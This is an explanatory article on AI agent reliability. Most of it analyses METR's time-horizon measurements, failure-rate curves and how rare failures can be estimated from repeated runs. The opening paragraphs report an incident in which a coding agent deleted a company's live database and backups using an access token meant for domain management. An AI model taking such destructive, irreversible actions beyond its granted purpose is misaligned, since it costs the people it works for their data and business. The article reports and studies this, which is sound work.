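In April 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database and attached backups of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. The deletion took nine seconds and a single request to the hosting company, Railway. PocketOS's founder, Jeremy Crane, described the incident in a post as lifeof_jer, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. He said that the agent had used an access token created for managing web domains, which also allowed it to delete storage, and that Railway kept the backups on the same storage volume as the data.

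PocketOS at first had to work from a three-month-old backup and rebuild customer records from payments, calendars and emails, according to Botcrawl. Tom's Hardware reported that Railway later restored the deleted data, apparently in full. But the disruption lasted more than 30 hours and halted some customers' business, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Claude-Powered AI Agent Deletes Production Database in 9 Seconds*.

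The agent couldn't undo the deletion, but the hosting company, Railway, could. Railway has since added a delay before deletions of this kind take effect. The delay gives someone time to cancel a wrong request, though it doesn't make an agent less likely to send one. The damage from an error therefore depends on the system in which the agent works as well as on the agent.

### Hard steps or bad luck?

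Finding the step where a run went wrong doesn't show that the step was hard, because every run that fails through a mistake has such a step. If each of a task's 100 steps succeeds 99% of the time, about 63 runs in 100 will contain an error. An annotator could name a decisive step in each of those runs, even though all the steps were equally hard.

Comparing many runs of the same task can show whether a few hard steps cause most of the failures. If all steps were equally hard, the first errors in those 63 runs would be scattered, with at most about one expected at any given step. In the migration with two steps that each succeed half the time, about 77 runs in 100 would fail, and around 70 of them would first go wrong at one of those two. If the same two steps also accounted for most failures in a new set of runs, hindsight couldn't explain the pattern.

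A more direct test is to start the agent many times from a correct state just before the step and count how often it gets the step wrong. Pushkin and Abbé in effect did this when they showed models one puzzle position at a time and found a few moves with error rates above 50%. A step is hard for an agent if the agent often gets it wrong in this test, whether or not the step ruined a particular run.

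If an agent succeeds after a suspect step is corrected, that is weaker evidence that the step caused the failure, because the agent might have succeeded on a second try anyway. *MASIF* (2026) reports that in one setting, where teams of agents worked on mathematics problems, 42.1% of failed runs succeeded when the researchers kept the suspect step unchanged and reran the rest. The step hadn't made failure inevitable in those runs. Correcting the suspect step gave no clear additional benefit over rerunning alone.

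In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) found that changing one action can rescue a failed run, even after accounting for the chance that a retry would succeed anyway. They collected 62 failed runs, averaging 66 steps, by small models on simulated office work, such as refunding customers for late deliveries. In each case, the agent had failed at least two of its three attempts at the task. Another model read the failed run and replaced one action, and the original agent continued from there. When the best of 13 models chose the replacement, the run succeeded 51.3 percentage points more often than when the agent's original action was repeated at the same step.

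More than one step can reasonably be blamed for ruining a run. In one refund task, the agent failed to send the customer a complete email. Replacing the email at step 43 led to success in five of five continuations, compared with one of five with the original email. Checking a particular order at step 34 led to success in three of five, compared with none.

A stronger agent may have few steps that it reliably gets wrong. Canale and Soulis tried to collect repeated failures from Qwen 3.8 Flash, which completed 92% of the late-delivery tasks on its first attempt. They found only three in 210 attempts, and when they restarted those runs partway through, the agent succeeded 60% to 80% of the time. On these tasks, most of its failures seem due more to chance than to hard steps.

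Predicting failure during a run is also difficult. Zhao and colleagues gave an AI monitor the beginnings of runs, and it flagged at most 8.7% of failures before they became unrecoverable. Predictors can look better when researchers test them across many tasks, because they may only be learning which tasks are hard. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) tests this with repeated runs of the same task by the same model. Predictions made early in a run are barely better than chance at telling which of those runs will fail, according to Wang and colleagues' summary of the results.

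## What does a time horizon leave out about differences between tasks?

METR's 50% time horizon summarizes an agent's results on many tasks as a single length of human working time. Two agents can have the same horizon even if one fails unpredictably across all the tasks and the other always fails on the same ones. Two tasks that take a person equally long can also differ greatly in how hard they are for an agent.

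### How METR calculates a horizon

METR first pays specialists in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do each task as quickly as they can. The specialists average about five years of relevant experience but know little about the project beforehand, like new contractors. They and the agents generally get the same instructions, to keep the comparison fair.

METR defines the length of a task as the geometric mean of the times humans took on successful attempts. This is the nth root of the product of n times, so attempts of 1, 2 and 4 hours give a length of 2 hours. If METR has no reliable human times for a task, it uses an expert's estimate or the time taken by someone who tested the task.

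The agent then makes six independent attempts at each task. Software grades each attempt as a pass or a fail, and reviewers check any that look like cheating.

Finally, METR fits a curve relating success to task length. The research note *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (METR, 2026) gives the formula. If a task takes a person time t and the agent's 50% horizon is h, the predicted odds of success are (h/t)^β. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so they equal 1 when t = h and the agent has a 50% chance. The exponent β determines how quickly success declines as tasks get longer. METR chooses the h and β that make the agent's results most likely, giving less weight to each task in a large family of similar ones. An 80% chance means odds of 4, so the 80% horizon is h/4^(1/β).

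METR first estimated GPT-5's time horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes for 50% success and 25 minutes for 80% success (tdo, 2025, *tdko's Shortform*). These estimates imply a β of about 0.82, so the curve predicts that GPT-5 succeeds 64% of the time on tasks half as long as its 50% horizon, 36% on tasks twice as long, and 13% on tasks ten times as long.

### Current figures and the limits of the earlier tasks

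*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the time horizon. The best models then had a 50% horizon of around 110 minutes, and the longest horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. After METR's November 2026 update, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cited a report in The Information that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. Task length now doubles roughly every 3.6 months, which is a tenfold increase each year, compared with a little over threefold at the earlier rate.

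In their update, Kinniment and colleagues also tested models on work that depends on judgement. Models designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. So a model with a time horizon of a working week on tasks with checkable answers may not do as well on open-ended research of the same length.

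METR's warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable applies to its earlier set of tasks, before the November update added much longer ones. That earlier set, described in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, had 228 tasks, none longer than 30 hours. Of these, 31 would take a person at least eight hours, and METR had timed people on only five of those 31.

The table shows how uncertain the estimates were. The first three rows come from METR, and the last comes from Cotra (2026), *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*.

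| Model | Tasks used | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | original 170 | 2.3 hours | 1.1 to 4.7 hours |
| GPT-5 | later 228 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | later 228 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | later 228 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

GPT-5's horizon rose by 55% when METR retested the same model with new tasks and new testing software. METR attributes such changes mainly to the new tasks and chance, and less to the software. The choice of tasks mattered even more for Opus 4.6, whose horizon fell from 12 hours to a little over seven when METR left out the roughly 15% of tasks that are public. Almost all of that drop came from a handful of research-engineering tasks on which the model did unusually well. Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the 12-hour figure literally, because there were few very long tasks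 and most of their human completion times were guesses.

### Tasks of the same length

Suppose two agents attempt many two-hour tasks. The first succeeds in half of its runs on every task. The second always succeeds on half of the tasks and always fails on the rest. The fitted curve depends only on average success at each length, so if the agents' averages also match at other lengths, both have a two-hour horizon. But if each agent runs every task five times, the first succeeds in all five runs on only 3% of tasks (0.5^5), while the second does so on 50%. The first succeeds at least once on 97% of tasks, and the second still on 50%.

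Real agents fall in between. METR examined GPT-5's results on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, a range that includes the model's original horizon. GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of these tasks, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

GPT-5's results were the same every time on about two-thirds of the tasks. With six runs per task, a 50% success rate on every task would have produced the same result every time on only 3% of them. If the tasks' success rates were spread evenly between 0 and 1, the share would still be only 29%.

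Suppose that GPT-5 succeeds half the time on each of the mixed tasks. Its average success rate is still 50%, but its pass^5 is 34% and its pass@5 is 66%. If the agent has just succeeded on a task, it has an 83% chance of succeeding on the same task again, compared with 17% if it has just failed. A company that knew only the horizon would expect a 50% chance in both cases, and might pay for several retries that are unlikely to work.

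Six runs can't show that an agent will always succeed or always fail at a task. An agent with a 90% success rate passes all six runs 53% of the time, and one with a 5% success rate fails all six 74% of the time. Whether GPT-5's success rate on the hardest third of tasks is 5% or zero barely changes its horizon, but it matters a great deal to someone who can retry, because retries can eventually succeed at 5% and never at zero.

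### Human time as a measure of difficulty

Tasks of the same length can differ this much because the steps that take a person longest may not be the ones an agent is most likely to get wrong. Suppose a two-hour task consists of 120 one-minute steps, and an agent gets each right 99.9% of the time. It completes the task in 89% of runs. A second task is the same except that the agent gets one step right only 10% of the time, perhaps because that step requires interpreting a diagram. It completes that task in 9% of runs. The agent's average success rate on these two-hour tasks is 49%, which would suggest a horizon of about two hours.

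Nguyen and Fithian's *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) measured difficulty separately from human time. It reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI models with item-response theory, a method developed for exams. An exam question that strong students often get wrong is hard even if it looks short. Likewise, the paper estimated how hard each task is for AI from which models solved it.

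In their main model, the logarithm of the odds of success is the AI's ability minus a constant times the task's difficulty. Difficulty is latent, meaning nobody observes it directly, and has three parts: one that depends on human time, one shared by similar tasks, and one specific to the task. With human time on a logarithmic scale, its relationship to difficulty can curve, whereas METR's formula makes it a straight line.

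One difficulty score per task still isn't enough, because an AI may be unusually good or bad at a particular task. Nguyen and Fithian therefore give each pair of AI and task its own success rate, which varies around the rate predicted from ability and difficulty. This accounts for the correlation between repeated runs, which agreed in 83% of cases, compared with the 60% expected if the runs were independent.

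Correlated runs also provide less information about an agent's average success rate. In the GPT-5 example, where the agent succeeds half the time on the mixed tasks, the correlation between two runs of the same task is two-thirds. Six runs of one task therefore provide about as much information about the average as 1.4 runs of different tasks. Adding tasks would reduce the uncertainty much more than repeating the existing ones.

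Nguyen and Fithian found that task difficulty barely changes as the time humans need rises from 2 to 30 minutes. Raising a model's horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore a much smaller advance than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although METR's formula treats these tenfold increases as equal.

To test whether the bend was real, Nguyen and Fithian repeatedly fitted their models without some families of tasks, then predicted the results on those families. Their predictions were better on all 12 measures of accuracy than those of a version of METR's curve in which all AIs share the same β. Most of the improvement was for AIs with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, such as those of the GPT-4 era. For the strongest AIs, the old and new curves are nearly the same, so the flat stretch changes estimates of past AI progress more than estimates of current horizons.

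Human time is still a good predictor of difficulty over the whole set of software tasks. When Nguyen and Fithian rescaled their ability scores, the scores matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly. So METR's chart may be a good record of general ability even where a horizon isn't quite the length at which a model succeeds half the time. But Nguyen and Fithian note that other researchers have found that human time predicts AI success poorly on video tasks and across a broad range of paid work. There is also no reason to assume that the straight-line relationship continues beyond 30 hours. It could flatten again, or steepen, among tasks that take a person weeks.

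### One curve for short and long tasks

METR's curve has only two parameters, so results on easy tasks can affect estimates for hard ones. METR showed this by changing Opus 4.6's results so that the model passed every run on tasks shorter than 15 minutes. This change lowered its 50% horizon from 12 hours to 9 and almost doubled its 80% horizon, to more than two hours.

This happens because the fit penalises unexpected failures heavily. The penalty for a failed run is minus the logarithm of the predicted chance of failure, so it rises from 0.7 when the curve predicts a 50% chance of success to 6.9, ten times as much, when it predicts 99.9%. When an agent occasionally fails very short tasks, the best fit is a shallower curve that gives those failures a higher probability. The shallower curve also predicts a higher chance of success on very long tasks, and the earlier set had no tasks over 30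 hours that could have corrected this.

A few unexpected failures can lower the 80% horizon and raise the 50% horizon. METR tried eleven other ways of fitting the data, including a Weibull survival curve. For recent models, the reasonable alternatives lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%. Using the same β for every AI gave the best predictions for families of tasks left out of the fit.

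In *Clarifying limitations of time horizon*, METR (2026) acknowledges that a more flexible curve would be better. It kept the simple one partly because the 80% horizon was something of an afterthought, meant as a check on the results, and because it wanted the method to be easy to understand. One reason METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon is that it would need many more very short tasks.

The 80% horizon also doesn't show whether an agent is reliable on any particular task. GPT-5's original 80% horizon of 25 minutes could mean that the model succeeds four times out of five on every 25-minute task, or that it always succeeds on four-fifths of them.

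An agent whose result on each task never varied could produce exactly the same curve. Suppose each task has an effective length, equal to its human time multiplied by a factor that differs between tasks, and the agent succeeds whenever the effective length is below 2 hours 17 minutes. For this agent to reproduce GPT-5's curve, the chance that the factor exceeds x must be 1/(1 + x^0.82). Half of all tasks would then have an effective length between about a quarter of their human time and four times it. For 13% of tasks, the effective length would be more than ten times the human time.

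This distribution has a heavy tail and an infinite mean. The true spread in difficulty is probably smaller, because GPT-5 sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed at the same task on a third of the tasks near its horizon, which rules out perfect consistency. But the curve alone can't distinguish differences in difficulty between tasks from randomness between runs of the same task, so an evaluator has to look at repeated runs of each task.

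### The tail in human times

Human times vary too, and METR's method gives less weight to the longest ones. Suppose three people finish a task in 1, 2 and 4 hours, and a fourth gives up after 8 hours. METR counts only the successes and records their geometric mean, 2 hours, as the task's length. If the fourth person would have finished after 16 hours, the geometric mean of all four times would be 3.4 hours and the ordinary mean 5.75 hours.

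The geometric mean suits METR's purpose in one respect, because the curve uses the logarithm of task length and the geometric mean comes from averaging logarithms. If times are lognormal, it estimates the median, so one very slow person can't shift it much. This typical time is reasonable for comparing tasks but would be too low for a company estimating its wage bill.

METR estimates that 80% of successful attempts take a time within a factor of about three of the task's true length. It models the variation as lognormal with σ = 0.78, which makes the mean 36% higher than the median. The cost of coding-agent sessions had a much heavier tail, with σ of about 2.35. Experts' guesses of task length are less accurate than timed attempts, with 80% within a factor of four. Nguyen and Fithian report that METR relied on an expert's guess for 29% of the tasks.

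Dropping the failed attempts is a bigger problem, because people are more likely to fail when a task would take them a long time. An attempt that ends when the person gives up or reaches a time limit is a censored observation, like an agent's run that someone stops early. Dropping these attempts makes the task look shorter than it is for a typical person, so agents that complete it look less capable.

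ErnestScribbler (2026) found in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* that taking failed human attempts into account raised the models' horizons by 28% to 47%, which would turn a two-hour horizon into 2.6 to 2.9 hours. Allowing for uncertainty in the human times widened the confidence intervals by 14%. If those times were systematically too high or too low by the typical difference between people, horizons would change by a factor of 2.3.

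Other errors in human times probably make the horizons too high. METR says its task lengths likely overestimate how long an expert would need, because professionals usually know their own projects better than its contractors know the test tasks. Random errors matter most for the longest tasks, because tasks whose times were overestimated are more likely to be listed among the longest. METR calculated that correcting for this could lower the best models' 50% horizons by about 30%, but the reduction could plausibly be anywhere from zero to 60%.

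The rate of progress is much less sensitive to such errors. In every version of ErnestScribbler's analysis, the doubling time changed by less than 10%. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor doesn't change the doubling time. If horizons of one and two hours should be 1.4 and 2.8 hours, the second is still twice the first.

An error that grows with task length would change the doubling time. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people. If METR did, it would have underestimated the length of long tasks by a larger factor than that of short ones. Recent models' horizons would then be too low by a larger factor than older models' horizons, and progress would be faster than METR's chart shows.

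A reliable doubling time for past progress also doesn't establish how fast future progress will be. Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, fitted four reasonable models of progress to METR's data on the 228 tasks. The models fitted about equally well and gave similar estimates of past progress, but very different forecasts.

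## Does an agent's failure rate fall as a task goes on?

An agent with a two-hour horizon succeeds on about half of two-hour tasks. Its chance on a four-hour task depends on its hazard rate, which is the rate at which it fails per hour of the task if it hasn't failed already. Hours here are the time a human would need for the work. If the hazard rate is constant, a four-hour task is like two two-hour tasks in a row, and the agent succeeds 25% of the time. If the rate falls as a task goes on, the agent does better on long tasks and worse on very short ones than a constant rate would predict.

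### A half-life for agents

Ord's 2025 argument for a constant failure rate applies the p^N calculation to a task made of equally long subtasks. The division can be arbitrary. In this model, only the total human time matters, so a 60-minute task is exactly as hard as six 10-minute tasks, or as one 20-minute task and forty 1-minute tasks.

If an agent's failure rate is constant, an agent that has worked for an hour without failing is just as likely to fail in the next minute as it was at the start. The agent then has a half-life, like a radioactive isotope, equal to its 50% horizon. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success.

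The model also implies that the 80% horizon should be ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), or 32%, of the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best agent in METR's first study, the 80% horizon was 15 minutes and the 50% horizon was 59 minutes, a ratio of 25%. Ord judged by eye that exponential curves fitted METR's results for six agents about as well as METR's own curves, with one parameter instead of two, and called for a formal comparison.

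A constant failure rate fitted the human data badly. People succeeded about half the time on 1.5-hour tasks, and still more than 20% of the time on 12-hour tasks. Ord wrote that a constant rate would predict 6.25% at 12 hours, but 12 hours is eight half-lives, so the prediction should be about 0.4%. The misfit is therefore much larger than Ord's essay suggests.

### Weibull curves and a change of mind

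Hamilton (2026) fitted METR's data with the Weibull curve, a standard next step in survival analysis. The curve gives the chance of success on a task of length t as S(t) = e^(−(t/λ)^k), where the scale λ stretches the curve and the exponent k sets its shape. The hazard rate is proportional to t^(k−1). It is constant when k = 1, rises when k is above 1, as for a car part that wears out, and falls when k is below 1. With k = 0.6, the hazard rate drops by 24% each time the task length doubles.

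The estimate of k was below 1 for every model. It was mostly between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models, and about 0.37 for people. More capable models had a longer scale, but their k did not differ. Hamilton read the low human figure as a sign that people who survive the first few minutes of a task rarely fail later, perhaps because they correct their errors better.

In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord accepted this result and withdrew the model with a constant failure rate. A curve with an extra parameter always fits at least as well, but Ord was persuaded because k was significantly below 1 for every model. It remained puzzling that Claude Opus 4.5 had a k similar to that of other models, since its very long 50% horizon and ordinary 80% horizon should have given it a low, human-like k.

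For a given horizon, a lower k means a higher success rate on tasks longer than the horizon and a lower one on shorter tasks. Suppose an agent with k = 0.6 and a person with k = 0.37 both have a two-hour horizon. The person would succeed more often on 20-hour tasks (20% versus 6%) but less often on 12-minute tasks (74% versus 84%).

Hamilton also compared the Weibull curve with METR's log-logistic curve. Each curve fitted better for seven models, and a combined analysis slightly favoured METR's. In METR's March 2026 tests, which included newer models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, the two curves predicted results on left-out task families about equally well. METR's curve also implies a falling hazard rate for most models, so the fall doesn't depend on choosing the Weibull.

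### Constant rates that differ between tasks

METR records whether an agent completed a task, not when it went wrong. Each task also has only one length, so the fitted curve compares success on ten-minute tasks with success on different tasks that take two hours. The failure rate can therefore fall along that curve without falling during any run.

Suppose that half of the tasks of every length are easy, with a constant hazard rate of 0.1 per hour, and the other half are hard, with a constant rate of 1 per hour. On very short tasks, the average hazard rate is 0.55 per hour. On three-hour tasks, the agent succeeds 74% of the time on the easy ones but only 5% of the time on the hard ones. Nearly all the remaining successes come from easy tasks, so the hazard rate calculated from the average success curve falls to 0.16 per hour, even though the rate on each task stays constant.

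Survival analysts call such hidden differences frailty. In a medical study, the frailest patients die first, so the death rate among the survivors falls even if nobody's health improves.

The gamma distribution gives a simple formula for this effect. Let r be the constant hazard rate on a task, so that the agent succeeds with probability e^(−rt), and let r follow a gamma distribution with shape a and mean a/b. Its density is proportional to r^(a−1)e^(−br). Multiplying this by e^(−rt) only changes b to b + t, so the average success rate is

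S(t) = (b/(b + t))^a.

The hazard rate of this average curve is a/(b + t). It starts at the mean rate, a/b, and falls towards zero. With a = 1 and b = 2 hours, the agent succeeds on 50% of two-hour tasks, 33% of four-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks. A constant rate shared by all tasks would give 50%, 25% and 6%.

When a = 1, this is METR's curve with a slope β of 1. Zhao shows that every METR curve with β of 1 or less is an average of exponential curves, so it could come from tasks that each have a constant failure rate. β is at most 1 whenever the published 80% horizon is no more than a quarter of the 50% horizon. GPT-5's original figures meet this condition, with an 80% horizon of 25 minutes and a 50% horizon of 137 minutes.

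The gamma distribution has a light tail, so a falling average rate doesn't require a few extraordinarily hard tasks. An exact Weibull curve does require them if every task has a constant rate. Zhao cites a 1986 result by the statistician Philip Hougaard that the rates must then follow a positive stable distribution with index k. This distribution has a heavy tail, in which the chance that a rate exceeds x falls roughly as x^(−k), and the mean rate is infinite.

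The result follows from the definition of a stable distribution, in which the sum of n independent draws has the same distribution as a single draw multiplied by n^(1/k). Let L(t) be the average of e^(−rt) over draws r. This average is L(t)^n for the sum of n draws and L(n^(1/k) × t) for the multiplied draw, so the two are equal. Multiplying t by n^(1/k) therefore multiplies −ln L by n, for every n. Only a power of t behaves this way, so −ln L(t) = (t/λ)^k, and L(t) is the Weibull curve.

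For k = 0.5, the distribution has a simple formula, so its tail is easy to calculate. If the 50% horizon is 137 minutes, half of all tasks have a half-life below three hours, a tenth have one below about six minutes, and a hundredth have one below four seconds. The agent would almost never complete a task with a half-life that short, even if it took a person only a minute.

The same Weibull curve can arise even if the hazard rate rises within every task. Suppose each task has its own Weibull curve with an exponent of 1.2, and task difficulty follows a stable distribution with index 0.5. Averaging over tasks gives another Weibull curve, with k = 1.2 × 0.5 = 0.6. Zhao proves that, in this family of models, a fitted k is only a lower limit on the exponent within tasks.

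Frailty could also explain why k is lower for people, even if they are no better at correcting errors. METR fits a separate curve for each AI model but pools people of different ability into a single curve. As Ord noted in 2025, averaging over those people would flatten the curve even if each of them had a constant failure rate.

### Unequal steps alone keep the rate constant

Differences in difficulty make the failure rate fall over a task only if steps in the same task tend to be similarly hard. If each step's difficulty is independent of the others, the average success rate over N steps is (mean p)^N, where p is the chance of succeeding at a step. This declines exponentially with N, so the failure rate stays constant however heavy the tail of the hazards.

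In the earlier example, where each step has a 2% chance of being hard, success falls from 33% at 100 steps to 11% at 200. That is the square of 33%, as it must be if success has a half-life. In the mixture of tasks with step success rates of 0.999 and 0.98, success falls from 52% to 42% over the same interval, and 42% is far above the 27% that squaring would give.

A k below 1 therefore isn't evidence that a few steps in each task are much harder than the rest, because it could also come from difficulty shared by a whole task, a failure rate that really falls during runs, or the way human time relates to difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, so the failure rate per human minute drops over that range for reasons unrelated to progress through a task.

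These explanations can lead to different advice. Suppose an agent has a two-hour horizon and k = 0.6, so it completes 35% of four-hour tasks. If the failure rate falls during each run, splitting a four-hour task into two fresh two-hour tasks makes the agent go through the early period, when the rate is highest, twice. Its chance of completing both halves is then 25%. If the rate is constant within tasks but differs between them, both halves have the same rate, and the chance stays at 35%.

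### Repeated runs of the same task

Running each task more than once helps distinguish between the explanations. If a task has a constant hazard rate r, two runs of length t both succeed with probability e^(−rt) × e^(−rt), which is also the probability that one run succeeds on an equally difficult task of length 2t. Averaged over tasks, pass^2 at one hour should therefore equal pass@1 at two hours. The matching length for pass@1 is less than two hours if the hazard rate rises within tasks, and more than two hours if it falls.

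Zhao applied this test to METR's data. For the ten models with horizons of at least 100 minutes in the later set of 228 tasks, the typical matching length was only about 1.4 times the original. Zhao also cites a related analysis by Alfredo Merlet Echavarría, in which the horizon for one success was 2.3 to 2.4 times as long as the horizon for succeeding in four runs out of four. A constant failure rate would make it four times as long.

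Zhao's main analyses found no clear evidence of a falling failure rate for any model, and some found evidence of a rising one. When Zhao compared only runs that METR had started at different times, the confidence interval lay entirely on the rising side for all five leading models in the original set of 170 tasks, and for three of the five models that could be compared this way in the later set. This result is fragile, because it disappeared for all ten leading models in the later set when the analysis included only tasks on which METR had timed people. Zhao also describes an anonymous paper, still under review, that corrected for differences between tasks by another method and found exponents above 1.

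Both approaches assume that runs of the same task are independent given the task's difficulty. If several runs fail because of the same broken server, their shared failures look like a rising hazard rate. Comparing runs started at different times reduces this problem.

Another assumption, that the first hour of a ten-hour task is as difficult as a one-hour task, is harder to defend. Zhao tested a version of it with arithmetic. A model received a starting number and two lists, and at each step had to multiply the current number by an entry from one list and add an entry from the other. Every 24-step problem was the first half of a 48-step problem, with identical numbers.

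Qwen3-8B got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the problem ended there, and in 573 of 800 when it continued to step 48. Lengthening the problem from 48 to 96 steps lowered the success of gpt-oss-20b, another open model, on the first 48 steps by 31.5 percentage points. For Qwen3-8B, the longer lists caused most of the drop, although they added only 144 tokens to the input. If long agent tasks likewise start with more files and longer instructions, METR's data could appear to show a rising failure rate even if the chance of failure stays constant within each run.

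Zhao could check every step of the arithmetic runs, so they also gave direct evidence about the failure rate within a run. On at least some of the 48-step problems, hazard accumulated faster in the second half than in the first. When Qwen3-8B received steps 25 to 48 as a fresh problem, with the correct number to start from, its error rate returned to about the level of a short problem. If the rate fell with progress, starting fresh would have raised it. But the runs tested only two small models doing arithmetic, and nobody has published a comparable test on METR's tasks.

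### How long is the 99% horizon?

The shape of the curve matters most at high reliability, where there is little data. METR originally estimated GPT-5's 50% horizon at 137 minutes. With an exponential curve, the 99% horizon would then be 137 × ln(0.99)/ln(0.5), or about 2 minutes. A Weibull curve raises the ratio of logarithms to the power 1/k, which gives about 7 seconds when k = 0.6.

| Curve with a 50% horizon of 137 minutes | Success on a 14-minute task | Success on a 23-hour task | 99% horizon |
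|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 93% | 0.1% | 2 minutes |
| Weibull, k = 0.9 | 92% | 0.4% | 74 seconds |
| Log-logistic, β = 0.82 | 87% | 13% | 30 seconds |
| Weibull, k = 0.6 | 84% | 6% | 7 seconds |

Ord puts the Weibull figure at a twentieth of the log-logistic one. The gap in the table is only about a factor of four because the log-logistic figure depends strongly on the slope, which is 0.82 there. Zhao estimated the slope (β) at 1.11 for GPT-5 from METR's data. With that slope and the same 50% horizon, the log-logistic figure would be just over two minutes, about 18 times the Weibull figure of seven seconds. Ord considers the Weibull curve slightly more plausible before seeing the data, but concludes that the data aren't enough to choose between the two and that 99% horizons are deeply uncertain.

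Rare failures on trivial tasks add to the uncertainty. One of METR's alternative curves caps success at 99.5% even on the easiest tasks, because people also fail such tasks about once in 100 to 200 attempts. Adding this cap alone to the log-logistic curve in the table cuts the 99% horizon from 30 seconds to 13. With a cap just below 99%, the curve would have no 99% horizon.

METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, for related reasons. Measuring one would require very short tasks, which are hard to design and hard to time people on. In its January 2026 note on limitations, METR estimates that each band of task lengths would need about 300 highly diverse tasks, since a narrower set could miss the kind of task that an agent fails in actual use. The share of tasks that are broken or wrongly graded would also have to be far below 1%. If such faults made 2% of the tasks impossible, a perfect agent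 would score 98%, and every model's 99% horizon would come out as zero. Hamilton estimates that telling the Weibull and log-logistic curves apart at the easy end would take more than 10,000 to 20,000 tasks.

METR nevertheless expects the 99% horizon to grow at about the same rate as the others, because the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates. If all horizons grow by the same factor, the success curve stretches towards longer tasks without changing shape, and its shape determines how far the 99% horizon lags behind the 50% horizon. With horizons doubling every 3.6 months, the 99% horizon would reach a given length about 22 months after the 50% horizon under the exponential, and about three years after under a Weibull with k = 0.6.

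### Other reasons why long tasks are hard

A longer task gives an agent more chances to fail, but it is also more likely to contain one very hard subtask. *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* builds a model from the second idea alone. Each of the task's n subtasks gets a random number, the agent gets m random numbers from the same distribution, and the agent succeeds if its highest number beats the task's highest. Each of the m + n numbers is equally likely to be the highest, so the chance of success is m/(m + n). If n is proportional to human time, this is METR's curve with β = 1.

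The fitted slopes for 14 AI models ranged from 0.71 to 1.13, reasonably close to 1. Errors in the human times would flatten the curves and could explain why most slopes were below 1. The slope for people was 0.56.

This model gives the same curve as the gamma example with a = 1, although it looks like an alternative to constant hazard rates. If the numbers are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 and the agent's highest number is u, it beats all n subtasks with probability u^n, which is exponential in n. Averaging over the possible values of u mixes exponential curves with different rates. A good fit to METR's curve therefore doesn't show that the hardest subtask decides the outcome.

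In reply, Ord suggested a more natural version, in which the agent has to pass every subtask in turn and each subtask has its own random success rate. He didn't know what curve this would produce. If the rates are independent, the curve is exponential again.

*5 Hypotheses for Why Models Fail on Long Tasks*, by a co-author of the time-horizon paper, lists other possible causes. Longer tasks may require more judgement or more specialised knowledge. They give random errors more chances to occur. They may be very different from the short tasks that models trained on, or lead models to imitate their own mistakes. They also require an agent to manage its time and computing budget, and models often persist with a failing approach.

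The judgement hypothesis fits METR's November 2026 finding that models designed no useful evaluations, but it is weaker for the earlier tasks, which software could grade. The co-author doubts that missing knowledge explains much of METR's results, because models seem to know the relevant fields well. Random errors are probably part of the explanation, though the post warns against treating human time as proportional to the number of steps an agent takes. The post also objects that the failure rate falls as a task goes on. This objection is weaker than it looks, because it relies on the same comparison between different tasks as Hamilton's analysis.

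None of the five hypotheses predicts that an agent's hazard rate falls during a run, as it might if the riskiest decisions came early. Random errors alone would keep the rate constant, and it should rise if models drift into unfamiliar territory or copy their earlier mistakes. If the main problem is judgement, knowledge or planning, long tasks are harder from the first step, and success should fall faster with task length than the error rate on short tasks predicts.

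## How can rare failures be estimated from a limited number of runs?

The simplest way to measure a failure rate is to run the agent many times and count the failures. Even a count of zero gives an upper limit on the failure rate. If each run independently fails with probability p, the chance of no failures in n runs is (1 − p)^n. This falls to 5% when p is about −ln(0.05)/n, or 3/n. After 300 runs without a failure, we can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1%.

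To show that an agent deletes the wrong database in fewer than one migration in 10,000, a company would need about 30,000 runs without a wrong deletion. If the true rate is one in 10,000, a trial of 10,000 runs has a 37% chance of including no wrong deletions. Measuring that rate with a standard error of 10% of its value would take about 100 wrong deletions, or a million runs.

Comparing two rare failure rates takes just as many runs. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, studied a small language model before and after training to write safer code. The failure was code that compared secret tokens in a way that can leak information through its running time. Two thousand outputs from each version typically contained no failures, so the upper limit on the failure rate was 0.15% for both. It took a few hundred thousand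 outputs to show that the training had made the failure rarer.

### Runs of the same task count for less

The 3/n rule assumes independent runs. Suppose an agent always deletes the wrong database when two databases have nearly identical names, and never does so otherwise. A company tests 300 different migrations 100 times each and sees no wrong deletions. The upper limit on the share of migrations with this problem is 3/300, or 1%, because repeating the same migration adds no information. If the chance of a wrong deletion were the same in every migration, all 30,000 runs would count and the limit would be 0.01%. An evaluator who doesn't know which case applies should use the number of tasks as n.

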